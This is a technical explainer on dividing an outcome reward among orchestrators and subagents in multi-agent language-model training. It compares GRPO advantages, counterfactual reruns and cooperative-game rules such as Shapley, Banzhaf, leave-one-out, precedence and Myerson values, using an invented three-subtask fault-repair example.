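# Assigning credit to subtasks when AI agents split a long task

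## The problem of dividing one final reward among many contributions

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action or participant contributed to a shared result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from the scores it receives. It became more pressing when developers began to train language models as agents, programs that search the web, run code and hand work to each other over hundreds of steps, because such a run usually ends in a single score for success or failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) collects 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026, of which only six deal with several agents working together.

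### A team of agents and its single score

When agents share a task, one of them usually acts as the orchestrator, which splits the task into subtasks, assigns them to other agents, called subagents, and combines the results. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, adopts a definition in which the orchestrator creates its subagents during the work and gives each one a role, a model, a set of tools and a description of its subtask. Several subagents can then work at once, and their number isn't fixed beforehand. The orchestrator in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, directs up to 100 subagents through as many as 1,500 coordinated steps. For the later K2.6, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of agent teams, gives figures of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

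A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, recorded for training. The outcome reward is the score for the finished task, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. A trainer can also give a subtask reward, which scores one subtask regardless of whether the whole task succeeds. For example, an agent might get a point for finding the faulty file even if the repair then fails. The outcome reward measures what the user wants, but it comes only at the end. Subtask rewards come sooner, but someone has to design them so that they don't train the agents to pursue something other than what the user wants.

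### How a reward changes an agent

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program makes the attempt's tokens slightly more probable if the score was good or slightly less probable if it was bad.

"Good" has to mean better than expected, though. A score of 1 carries no lesson if the model solves the task every time. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the score, and the remainder, the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. In the usual notation, the state value V(s) is the expected outcome reward from a given point s in the rollout onward, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a at that point and then carries on as it normally would. The advantage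 is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose an agent that has just read a bug report fixes the bug 40% of the time, and 70% of the time once it has opened a certain log file. Opening the file then has an advantage of 0.3.

Nobody knows these values in advance. One established method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict them, which Zhang calls notoriously difficult for texts of thousands of tokens. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model, does without the second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each attempt's reward R with those of its group:

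A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four rollouts of a task succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. *SPPO* (2026) derives the general rule for pass-or-fail tasks, in which a success earns √((1−p)/p) and a failure −√(p/(1−p)) at a success rate of p. A team that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.33 for each success and −3 for each failure. Some trainers don't divide by the standard deviation, and neither do Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Without that division, the success in the group of four gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) traces mainly to tasks that are far too easy or far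 too hard.

In the original work, the model wrote 64 answers to each question, and every token in an answer received that answer's advantage. This is crude but workable for a short piece of mathematics. Even there, *DeepSeekMath* got better results when a separate model scored each step of the reasoning than when each answer received a single final score.

### What equal credit does to a long run

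Developers kept GRPO's equal credit when they applied it to agents. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) describes training that assigns the final score of a repair attempt to everything the agent wrote during it. In a team trained this way, the orchestrator and every subagent receive the same score. A subagent that ran a useless search gets a positive advantage if the others still complete the repair, which makes the useless search more likely next time. If one subagent finds the fault but another writes a bad patch, both get a negative advantage.

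*AdaStep* (2026) reports measured examples of this problem in GiGPO, which already refines GRPO by comparing actions that different rollouts took from the same situation. In a simulated household task, four rollouts cleaned the same pot at the same sink, but only one went on to succeed. GiGPO gave the cleaning an advantage of 4.13 in that rollout and −0.74 in each of the other three. In a shopping task, two rollouts made the same correct click and both succeeded, one in 8 steps and the other, after a detour, in 23. GiGPO gave the click an advantage of 3.33 in the short rollout and −1.51 in the long one.

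The errors from equal credit average out over enough rollouts. An action that helps turns up more often in successes than in failures, so its average advantage is positive and training reinforces it. (The four figures for the pot add up to +1.91.) This is why GRPO works at all, but the number of rollouts it takes depends on how long the runs are.

A small calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that each step of a run goes right or wrong like the toss of a fair coin, and that the run succeeds when most of its steps go right. Half of all runs then succeed, so GRPO gives a success +1 and a failure −1. Now look only at the runs in which the first step went right:

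| Steps in the run | Share of these runs that fail anyway | Average advantage of the right first step | Runs needed to tell that average from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.50 | 12 |
| 11 | 38% | 0.25 | 62 |
| 101 | 46% | 0.08 | 627 |

The last column gives the number of runs needed for the average to be two standard errors above zero. That number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run. At 101 steps, training penalizes a correct first step almost as often as it rewards it.

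Other assumptions give other rates. Zhang's survey of credit assignment estimates that the signal for each action, relative to the noise, is about 100 times worse at 100 turns than at one. The survey of agent teams gives no figure, on the ground that the rate depends on the noise in the particular task, which seems safer. For example, in a task where every step has to go right, a wrong step never earns a reward, but correct steps are often punished. With ten steps that each go right 90% of the time, 65% of runs fail, and in the average failed run eight or nine of the ten punished steps were correct.

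Real runs are long enough for this problem to matter. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, Zhang records an average of about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about search agents, where a single outcome reward has to supervise more turns as runs get longer.

The most direct evidence for teams comes from *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study trained a research agent and its subagents on questions that require long web searches, with four rollouts per question and a reward only for a correct final answer. A separate model judged whether each subagent's report was helpful, neutral or harmful. Before reinforcement learning, the team answered 72.50% of questions correctly on the benchmark BrowseComp, and 27.11% of the reports were judged helpful. After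 training in which all agents shared the team's advantage, accuracy fell to 71.00% and the share of helpful reports fell to 21.15%.

Shared credit cannot fully explain the small loss of accuracy, since accuracy also fell (to 70.39%) when only the main agent learned and the subagents stayed fixed. The decline in helpful reports is stronger evidence that shared credit does harm, because the helpful share held at 27.42% with fixed subagents. When Wu and colleagues stopped harmful reports from inheriting positive advantages and helpful ones from inheriting negative advantages, accuracy rose to 73.49%.

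### Which moment, and which agent

Temporal credit is about which steps in a run changed its chance of success. Jung and colleagues measure it as the change in state value over a stretch of actions. They restore the states just before and just after the stretch, let the agent continue the task several times from each, and subtract the earlier state's success rate from the later state's.

Multi-agent credit assignment is about how much the result depended on each subagent. Assigning credit to moments in time doesn't settle this. If three subagents work in parallel and report together, the state value changes once, when the reports come in, and the order of events can't be used to divide that change among the three. Also, if a subagent ran forty searches, knowing its fair share of the credit doesn't show which searches contributed to it.

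When agents share one reward for a long delegated task, a subagent can do almost nothing and get the same credit as the rest, which economists call free-riding. Contributions can also be very uneven. Zhang describes a critic agent whose one message, that the plan cannot work, turns a 1,500-step run from failure into success. Equal credit would reward that message no more than routine chatter. The orchestrator also decides whether to create a subagent at all, and a rollout in which it created one doesn't show how the same run would have gone without that subagent.

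According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's developers froze the subagents and trained only the orchestrator to avoid "credit assignment ambiguity" and unstable training. This avoids only part of the problem, because the orchestrator's long series of decisions still needs temporal credit assignment. It also means the subagents learn nothing from the team's results.

### A team that repairs a fault

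In an invented example, a team of agents must repair a software fault through three subtasks: locating the fault (L), writing the patch (P) and writing tests (T). The outcome reward is 1 if the repair works and 0 if it does not. For any set S of subtasks, the coalition value v(S) is the expected outcome reward when only the contributions in S are present, which here equals the probability of a successful repair.

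| Contributions present | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| L | 0 |
| P | 0.2 |
| T | 0 |
| L and P | 0.6 |
| L and T | 0 |
| P and T | 0.3 |
| L, P and T | 0.9 |

The fault remains without a patch, so every row without P is zero. A patch works one time in five if the team doesn't know where the fault is, and three times in five if it does. Tests also help because the team can catch a bad patch before submitting the work.

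Dividing the full team's 0.9 into credit shares for L, P and T is hard because the subtasks depend on each other. Locating the fault is worth nothing by itself, 0.4 to a team that already has a patch, and 0.6 to a team that has both a patch and tests. Any of these figures could be considered L's contribution, so dividing the credit requires a rule, such as the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, to turn them into one number.

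Ordinary training produces results for only the last row of this table, because the team carries out all three subtasks in every rollout. Under GRPO, each success gives all three subagents an advantage of about 0.33, and each failure gives all three −3, including the one that correctly located the fault before a bad patch went in. Filling in the other rows requires either extra runs with contributions left out or somebody's judgment of how those runs would have turned out.

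Open-source funding faces the same problem, except that it divides money instead of training updates. Users and donors can put a value on a finished program. But the program depends on libraries that other people wrote, which depend on further libraries, and a donation to the program reaches none of them unless someone decides how much to pass down. The libraries are free, so their prices can't determine how to divide the donation, and much of their value appears only in combination, as with L and P. Unlike a trainer of agents, a funder can't rerun ten years of software development without a given library to see what difference it made. Deep Funding, an experiment in paying projects according to how much other software depends on them, therefore uses people's judgments of relative worth.

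## Choosing what counts as a contribution and what removing it means

The credit shares in the fault-repair team's table depend on treating the three subtasks as the contributions and on what leaving one out is taken to mean. A developer who changes either choice gets different shares for the same team.

### How large a piece to credit

The smallest unit is a single token. VinePPO, a method for mathematical reasoning described in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, estimates the value of a point in the text by having the model continue from there several times and averaging the rewards. This can show exactly where an argument went wrong. But for a software repair of 131,000 tokens, running four continuations from each token would require 524,000 partial reruns, most of them for tokens that don't affect the outcome.

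Larger units require less computation. SPO, also for mathematics, splits the reasoning where it moves from one sub-problem to the next, for example between setting up an equation and solving it. The credit then depends on where the splits are. An agent's work divides more naturally into turns, each consisting of one response from the model and the environment's reply. At four continuations per turn, an attempt of 64 turns needs 256 continuations. Turn-PPO treats each turn as a single action, and Zhang reports that it trained more stably than ordinary PPO in a simulated shop and a puzzle game. However, a turn may contain both a good plan and a mistyped command, which then get the same credit.

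In a team, the work on a subtask usually reaches the other agents as one message. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assign credit to whole messages in *The Trace Is the State*, so each run in their teams has only two to ten units to credit. Using whole messages suits subagents that work in parallel, since each returns its own report, but it doesn't divide the credit among the steps that produced the report.

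Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, credit a whole agent. In CCPO, their method, one model (the Thinker) writes out reasoning and another (the Solver) gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward the Solver earns by answering alone. The comparison needs few extra runs and exposes free-riding, because the Thinker gets no credit when the Solver would have succeeded anyway. The credit can be negative, since in some pairings the Solver did better alone. But an agent that handled three subtasks and failed at one would still get a single number.

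The orchestrator's decisions can also be units, such as whether to create a subagent or which one gets the next piece of work. Zhang's survey of agent teams describes Puppeteer, which freezes the subagents and trains a central critic, a network that predicts outcomes, to judge such decisions. A run contains few of these decisions, and each matters a great deal. But every alternative leads to a run with a different structure, so comparing them takes a lot of compute.

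The choice of unit also determines the size of the table of coalition values, since n contributions can be present or absent in 2ⁿ combinations. Three subtasks give 8 rows, while 64 turns would give about 18 billion billion. A trainer who uses several units at once must split the reward between them. Otherwise, as Zhang warns, a decisive message can earn credit twice, once as a message and again through the decision to delegate the work behind it.

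### What takes the place of the missing work

A subtask's contribution depends on what we assume would have happened without it. The table below extends the fault-repair example with invented figures for four such assumptions. "Nothing" means the subtask is deleted, as in the original table. The fixed defaults are to name the file where the error appeared (for L), submit the code unchanged (for P) and run the project's existing tests (for T). In the other two cases, a weaker model redoes the subtask or the same model makes a fresh attempt.

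| Original work kept | Nothing | Fixed default | Weaker model | Fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| P | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| L and P | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| L and T | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| P and T | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| L, P and T | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The simplest measure is leave-one-out credit, the full outcome minus the outcome with one contribution removed. If removal means deletion, the credit is 0.6 for L, 0.9 for P and 0.3 for T, so the patch looks most valuable. If it means substituting a weaker model, L gets 0.4, P only 0.2 and T 0.1, because the weaker model writes a decent patch once it has the location. A developer deciding where to pay for the stronger model needs the substitution figures, since the deletion figures would wrongly favor P over L.

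Deletion also gives the other agents inputs they never receive in practice. The patch-writer has always worked from a location report, which is now missing. Suppose that a patch-writer used to working alone would search for the fault itself and, with tests, succeed with probability 0.5 instead of the table's 0.3. Then a third of L's credit of 0.6 comes from the patch-writer being unprepared for a missing report, not from the value of the location.

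Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the next agent reads a message word for word, deleting it shifts the distribution of that agent's inputs by at least 1 − p, on a scale from 0 to 1, where p is the probability that the sender would have written an empty message anyway. The shift creates an offset in the credit that more runs don't shrink. The offset is the same for every message the sender might have written at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank, but it can distort comparisons between agents. Chen and colleagues call the offset a bias, which is fair if credit is meant to measure how good a message was. But if credit is meant to measure how much the team would lose without the sender, the offset should count, including the effect of the next agent's confusion.

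On 150 mathematics problems with a three-agent team, Chen and colleagues found no difference in reward between deleting the first agent's message and replacing it with a placeholder that contributed nothing (p = 0.92). Either both confuse the other agents equally or neither confuses them much, but the result doesn't show which. It also doesn't apply to defaults with real content, such as an existing set of tests.

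Fresh attempts avoid unfamiliar inputs altogether. C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, returns to the point just before a message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each. If Q_j is the average reward after alternative j, then

credit of j = Q_j − average Q of the other alternatives

The last column of the table is 0.9 throughout because a fresh attempt is, on average, as good as the original, but individual attempts still differ. Suppose the locator names the right place nine times in ten, and the team succeeds 98% of the time after a right report and 18% of the time after a wrong one. Compared with an average attempt, a right report gets +0.08 and a wrong one gets −0.72. These scores can train the locator, but they can't show whether the team needs one because they average to zero across attempts.

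For the same reason, comparing a contribution with fresh attempts at the same job gives it almost no credit if the model does that job equally well every time. Chen and colleagues studied a ten-agent chain whose first agent only restated the problem. They ranked that agent's alternative outputs twice, using a separate set of continuations each time. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.64 in a two-agent chain where the first agent produced a plan that could be good or bad.

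Whichever stand-in is used, everything downstream has to run again, because the original patch already contains L's finding and deleting the report afterwards would not remove it. The developer must also decide whether the orchestrator may respond to the removal. If it detects the gap and creates a new locator, v(P, T) rises towards 0.9 and L's credit falls towards zero.

According to Chen and colleagues, a rerun is exact if the developer records and restores everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, memory and routing decisions. Resampling a random component adds noise but not bias. If the rest of the run depends on something unrecorded, such as a database that the first run altered, the rerun is not guaranteed to be exact.

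Logs alone can't replace reruns here, as Zhang proves with an abstract example. In a concrete version, an agent picks one of two tools depending on a hidden server condition, and it always succeeds. The first tool might work in both conditions and the second only in the condition where the agent picks it, or the reverse might be true. The logs are identical either way, but the first tool is worth half a point more than the second if it is the one that works in both conditions, and half a point less if it isn't.

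### Luck and skill

Suppose the full repair fails because a download timed out, and a rerun without the tests (T) succeeds because the download worked. Subtracting one result from the other would wrongly attribute the failure to the tests. Averaging over many reruns removes the effect of such chance events slowly, while making the same events occur in both runs removes it immediately.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a minimal example. A fair coin pays 100 or nothing, and the agent's single action adds 1 or 0. If two runs with different actions share the same coin flip, their payoffs differ by exactly 1, so one comparison is enough to measure what the action is worth. With separate flips, the difference has a standard deviation of about 71, and about 20,000 pairs of runs are needed to put the average difference two standard errors from zero.

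Their method starts from a recorded run with outcome Y and a set Z of its actions:

f(Z) = Y − Y_Z

Z is the set of actions removed, whereas S in v(S) is the set of contributions kept. Y_Z is the outcome when a stand-in policy chooses the actions in Z again, with the environment's randomness held fixed. The Shapley value then divides the total effect among the individual actions. An action that could not have changed the outcome gets zero credit, even if the run went well.

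In practice, the simulator goes through the recorded run step by step and reuses the recorded result while the state and action match the record. Once they differ, it draws new randomness, returning to the record if the run reaches the recorded state again. The noise therefore only partly cancels. Taken literally, this rule would flip the coin again in the example above, because the action has changed, unless the flip was already part of the state.

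Li, Lee and Bareinboim trained agents on these credits in small artificial environments. In one, SkillLuck, the first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to a branch where chance does. Several older methods did as well or better without extra noise, but the new method beat them all when every reward carried random noise with a standard deviation of 3. In another environment, where only the first of 100 actions mattered, the new method found the best policy in every run, compared with about 58% of runs for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and 5% for PPO.

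The results were weaker in a chain where every action mattered and each step offered a tempting shortcut. Only this method still worked beyond ten steps, but it needed one perfect run to start from and a scheme for replaying important runs. It also used 16 simulated alternatives per recorded run, so it lost its advantage in total simulation. The gains therefore come mainly where few actions matter and noise is heavy. Long agent runs may well be like that, but these experiments used no language models, and the method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states.

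The choice of stand-in affects how credit is divided here too. In a small grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal in 13 steps. With random actions as the stand-in, credit was nearly even, because one wrong step could ruin the run. With a stand-in that walked the shortest path and ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit. Credit went instead to the key, the door and the moves in the first room that the stand-in would have got wrong.

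Holding randomness fixed doesn't remove every kind of luck. If the locator guesses a file at random and hits the right one, the guess caused the repair, so a comparison on that one run rewards it. Only repeating the comparison over many faults exposes the guessing. Conversely, Zhang points out that a search that found nothing may have been the best choice given what the agent knew, and that most current methods don't separate bad decisions from missing information.

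### The orchestrator's own share

The orchestrator created L, P and T, so deleting its work leaves no subtasks to compare. CCPO has the same problem with the Solver, because there is no answer without it. Li, Tian and colleagues therefore give the Solver a blend of the team's reward and the reward the Solver gets when working alone.

The orchestrator can be counted as a player by setting v(S) to zero for every set without it. Its leave-one-out credit is then the entire outcome, 0.9. Its Shapley value, which averages its added value over the orders in which players could join, would be 0.32. Neither figure depends on how well the orchestrator split the task. Comparing the team with a single agent that does the whole repair is more informative. If that agent succeeds half the time, splitting the task added 0.4, though this figure covers the orchestrator and its subagents together.

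Comparing alternative splits comes closer to measuring what the orchestrator controls. Suppose the three-way split succeeds 90% of the time, a two-way split without a locator 70%, and a single agent 50%. C3's formula subtracts the average of the alternatives from each option's success rate, so the three-way split gets 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the decision to use a single agent gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. This method also covers decisions not to create a subagent, for which Zhang had found no credit method by May 2026. However, every trial of every split requires a full run of the team.

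The simplest option is to divide credit only among the subagents and train the orchestrator on the plain outcome reward or not at all. But if the orchestrator creates two subagents to locate the same fault, each looks nearly worthless because the other would have found it, and training penalizes them for the orchestrator's mistake. Credit is also hard to compare between runs with different teams. Zhang lists as an open problem how to assign Shapley credit among agents that the orchestrator chose.

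### A decision procedure

1. Start with the subtask as the unit, since its report is the smallest piece that the other agents read. Move to turns if a subagent's own run is too long to learn from one number, and to whole subagents if only a few reruns are affordable.
2. Choose the stand-in by the use of the credit. Fresh attempts suit training, because they compare outputs that the agent could really have produced. A weaker model or a fixed default shows whether a subtask is worth its price. Deletion makes sense where subagents sometimes fail to report in real use, so that the others have to cope with the gap anyway.
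3. Restore the full state before each rerun and reuse the recorded randomness where the simulator allows it. Where it doesn't, repeat each comparison and report the spread.
4. Compare alternative splits if the orchestrator is learning and the budget covers whole runs. Leave it outside if it is fixed. Count it as a player only when the shares must add up to a total that includes it, as when dividing a payment, and then use a single agent as its stand-in.

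## Computing shares with the Shapley value and its rivals

After choosing the contributions and the stand-in for missing work, a developer can fill in the table of coalition values by rerunning the task. The developer then needs a rule for turning that table into credit shares. Cooperative game theory, which studies how groups divide what they earn together, has several such rules, and they give different shares even for the small fault-repair team.

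A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives every subset S a number v(S), which is zero for the empty set. Here the players are the location (L), the patch (P) and the tests (T), and the numbers are success rates. The definition assumes that a group's value depends only on which players are in it. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) object that the same agents can produce different results if they work in a different order or route their messages differently. A developer therefore has to fix the order and the routing before v(S) has a definite value.

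### The fault repair in six orders

*A Value for n-Person Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the best-known rule, now called the Shapley value. To compute it, we add the players one at a time, credit each with the change in v when it joins, and average each player's credit over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

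Three subtasks can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | L adds | P adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, P, T | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| L, T, P | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| P, L, T | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| P, T, L | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| T, L, P | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| T, P, L | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.267 | 0.517 | 0.117 |

In the order P, T, L, for example, the patch raises the success rate from 0 to 0.2, the tests raise it to 0.3 and the location raises it to 0.9. The averages add up to the team's 0.9, apart from rounding.

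The same calculation as a formula, where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain player i, is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, it is 1/3 when i joins first, 1/3 when i joins last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases where i joins second. L's share is therefore 0.4/6 + 0.6/3 = 0.267.

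In the order T, P, L, we measure what the location adds to a team that already has the other two pieces. These orders don't describe when the work was done, so this one doesn't imply that anyone wrote the patch before looking for the fault.

### Why four axioms lead to one formula

No team of agents forms by random arrival, so the case for the formula rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N). L, P and T must divide exactly 0.9.
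- Symmetry: two subtasks that add the same amount to every group get equal shares, however much work each one took.
- Null player: a subtask that adds nothing to any group gets nothing, like a status report that no other agent reads.
- Additivity: if the outcome reward is the sum of two scores, such as one for a working repair and one for readable code, a subtask's share is the sum of its shares in each score.

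Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. The reason is easiest to see if we split the table into Harsanyi dividends. A group's dividend is the part of its value that its smaller subgroups don't account for. *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) uses these dividends throughout its comparison of sharing rules. P alone has a dividend of 0.2. L and P together reach 0.6, which is 0.4 more than P alone, so their dividend is 0.4. P and T reach 0.3, so theirs is 0.1. These dividends add up to 0.7, and the full team's value is 0.9, so the remaining 0.2 is the dividend of all three together.

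Additivity lets us divide each dividend separately and add the results. The 0.4 dividend requires only L and P, so the null-player axiom gives T none of it. Neither L nor P can obtain it without the other, so symmetry gives them equal parts, and efficiency makes each part 0.2. Doing this for all four dividends gives the shares in the table above, which are the only ones the axioms allow.

### Leave-one-out credit and the Banzhaf value

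The leave-one-out credits of 0.6 for L, 0.9 for P and 0.3 for T add up to 1.8, twice what the team achieved. The Banzhaf value gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 0.85. It averages a player's marginal contributions over all groups of the others with equal weight, so for L it is (0 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.6)/4. The dividends explain both totals:

| Subtasks needed | Dividend | Each gets: Shapley | Each gets: Banzhaf | Each gets: leave-one-out |
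|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L and P | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| P and T | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| L, P and T | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Leave-one-out credit gives every member the whole dividend, since removing any one of them loses all of it. This correctly measures what the team would lose, but the losses overlap and add up to 1.8, so they can't serve as shares of 0.9. A developer could halve them to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.15, which differs from Shapley's division.

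Leave-one-out credit is attractive because it needs only n + 1 coalition values, whereas the exact Shapley value needs 2ⁿ. It is also the term of the Shapley sum in which a player joins last, as Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional RL*, where they use it to estimate the whole sum. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does the same in a training method called SHARP, stating the Shapley formula and then scoring each subagent by a single leave-one-out difference. The orchestrator's score is a multiple of the average of its subagents' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

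The estimate's accuracy depends on the team. Feng and colleagues report that it tracks the exact Shapley value closely in their systems of language models. In the fault-repair team, it ranks the subtasks in the same order as the Shapley value but gives each a higher value, because L, P and T depend on each other. Where agents can replace each other, the estimate can be too low, since removing one of them has little effect on the team's result.

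A developer could also assign credit using each agent's score when it works alone, which is the term of the Shapley sum for joining first. In the repair team, this would give P 0.2 and the others nothing. Feng and colleagues compared solo scores with leave-one-out credit across five pools of models, twelve ways of combining them and twelve datasets. They found no significant relationship in 12 of 15 groupings of pool and type of method, and a correlation of at most 0.29 in the other three.

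The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting. According to *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, it depends on the number of ways a voter can swing the result, whereas the corresponding Shapley measure depends on the number of orders in which the voter is pivotal. The two values are close in the repair team. They differ more when many subtasks depend on each other, because Banzhaf gives each member of a group of k only 1/2^(k−1) of the group's dividend. If a task needs ten subtasks and fails without any one of them, Shapley gives each 0.1, Banzhaf gives each about 0.002, and leave-one-out gives each 1. Banzhaf weights suit a team whose subagents each fail to report about half the time, independently of each other, but they divide credit poorly across a long chain of necessary steps.

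### When either of two subtasks is enough

Suppose an orchestrator sends two subagents, A and B, to look for the same fault, and either report is enough for a successful repair. Then v(A) = v(B) = v(A, B) = 1. Removing A changes nothing because B is still there, and the reverse is also true, so leave-one-out credit gives both of them zero. In the Shapley average, whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half. (Banzhaf also gives one half each here, but with three interchangeable subagents it gives each one quarter, and a quarter of the credit disappears.)

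This happens in real workflows. Jiang and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for four agents answering medical questions and compared the resulting ranking of the agents with the one from leave-one-out credit. The rank correlation was 0.44, where 1 means the same order, and it fell to 0 in the case with a redundant endpoint. In another workflow, on medical safety, one agent assessed the risk and a later one recommended the next step. Jiang and colleagues removed each agent in turn and added up the losses in score. The risk assessor accounted for 5% of the total and the recommender for 78%. When they instead inserted strong false statements into each agent's work, the figures were 35% and 32%. They attribute such gaps to later agents rebuilding the missing work, which makes the earlier agent look redundant when it is removed but not when it misleads the others.

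Redundancy can also be partial. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) considers several attempts at a problem that follow the same line of reasoning, where each extra copy adds less value than the one before. In its formula, with the constants set to 1, m copies are worth log(1 + m), so four copies are worth 1.61. Shapley gives each copy 0.40. Leave-one-out gives each 0.22, which leaves nearly half the value unassigned.

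Under Shapley credit, an agent that perfectly duplicates another's work earns as much as the other agent, so a trainer can't rely on the Shapley value to discourage duplicated work. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, say that a duplicating agent earns close to nothing under Shapley credit, but that is true of leave-one-out credit.

Whether one half is better than zero depends on what the credit is used for. Zero is right for a developer deciding whether to drop one of the subagents, though dropping both would lose the whole repair. Zero is wrong for training, because both subagents did useful work and neither learns from it.

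### Subtasks that come in order

Counting only the order in which the work happens gives no credit to L, the step that finds the location and makes a good patch possible. One reason to count only that order is that the patch-writer can't read the location before someone has found it. If L, P, T is the only feasible order, the marginal contributions are 0, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9.

This is the simplest case of a value that Faigle and Kern introduced in 1992 for games with precedence constraints. As Algaba and van den Brink explain, it averages a player's marginal contributions only over the orders that respect the constraints. It keeps efficiency, the null-player axiom and additivity, but replaces ordinary symmetry with "hierarchical strength", the share of feasible orders in which a player is the last member of a group to arrive. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game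 Theory* (2019) notes that a player with more hierarchical strength therefore gets a larger share, all else being equal. P always arrives after L, so P gets everything the pair earns. If the tests can come at any time, L still gets 0, while P gets 0.8 and T gets 0.1.

The value works well when each stage is useful by itself, for example when a subagent delivers a data set that people could use even if the planned analysis were never done. It also handles late duplicates well. If A reports the fault and B then reports it again, A gets 1 and B gets 0, which is sensible if B could have read A's report.

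Averaging over only the feasible orders has a less obvious weakness. Suppose subtasks A and B are worth 1 together and nothing separately, and can come in either order, so each gets 1/2. Now add a status report that contributes nothing and must follow A. Three orders are feasible, and B completes the pair in two of them. A's share therefore drops from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the status report earns nothing. Algaba and van den Brink describe this influence of irrelevant players and a modified value that removes it.

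The permission value gives the enabling step much more credit. A player can act only if everyone it depends on is present, and a group is worth only as much as the largest part of it that can act. In the chain from location (L) to patch (P) to tests (T), a patch without a location is therefore worth nothing, and so are tests without both. The ordinary Shapley value of this restricted game is 0.4 for L, 0.4 for P and 0.1 for T. As long as extra players never lower the value, a step earns at least as much as any step that directly depends on it. However, the model is inaccurate in setting v(P) to 0, because the patch-writer succeeds one time in five without a location.

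*HiveMind* (2025) takes a similar approach to a workflow in which agents pass work forward in layers. It assigns zero value to any group of agents that can't produce a final output, then computes the ordinary Shapley value. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) gives an example with a lever and a door, in which the agent that makes the other's success possible gets an equal share.

For most agent teams, the ordinary Shapley value is the better starting point. The table of coalition values already shows that L is useless without P, so restricting the orders as well counts that dependence twice, to L's disadvantage.

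### Subtasks that communicate along a graph

In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), Myerson proposed a value for teams that have no fixed order but where not every agent can communicate with every other. The players are points on a graph, and links show who can communicate. If a group is split into separate pieces on the graph, it earns only the sum of what the pieces earn on their own. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of the game with these adjusted earnings.

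Suppose the patch-writer (P) and the test-writer (T) can communicate only through the locator (L). Without L, they can't combine their work, and v(P, T) falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the value P achieves alone. The shares become 0.3 for L, 0.5 for P and 0.1 for T. L's share rises slightly because it now carries messages as well as finding the fault.

*Allocation Rules for Network Games* (Jackson, 2003) gives two conditions that together only this value meets when separate parts of the network don't affect each other. Each connected part of the network keeps what it earns, and cutting a link changes the shares of the two players it joined by the same amount. In the repair team, cutting the link between L and T lowers each of their shares by 0.1.

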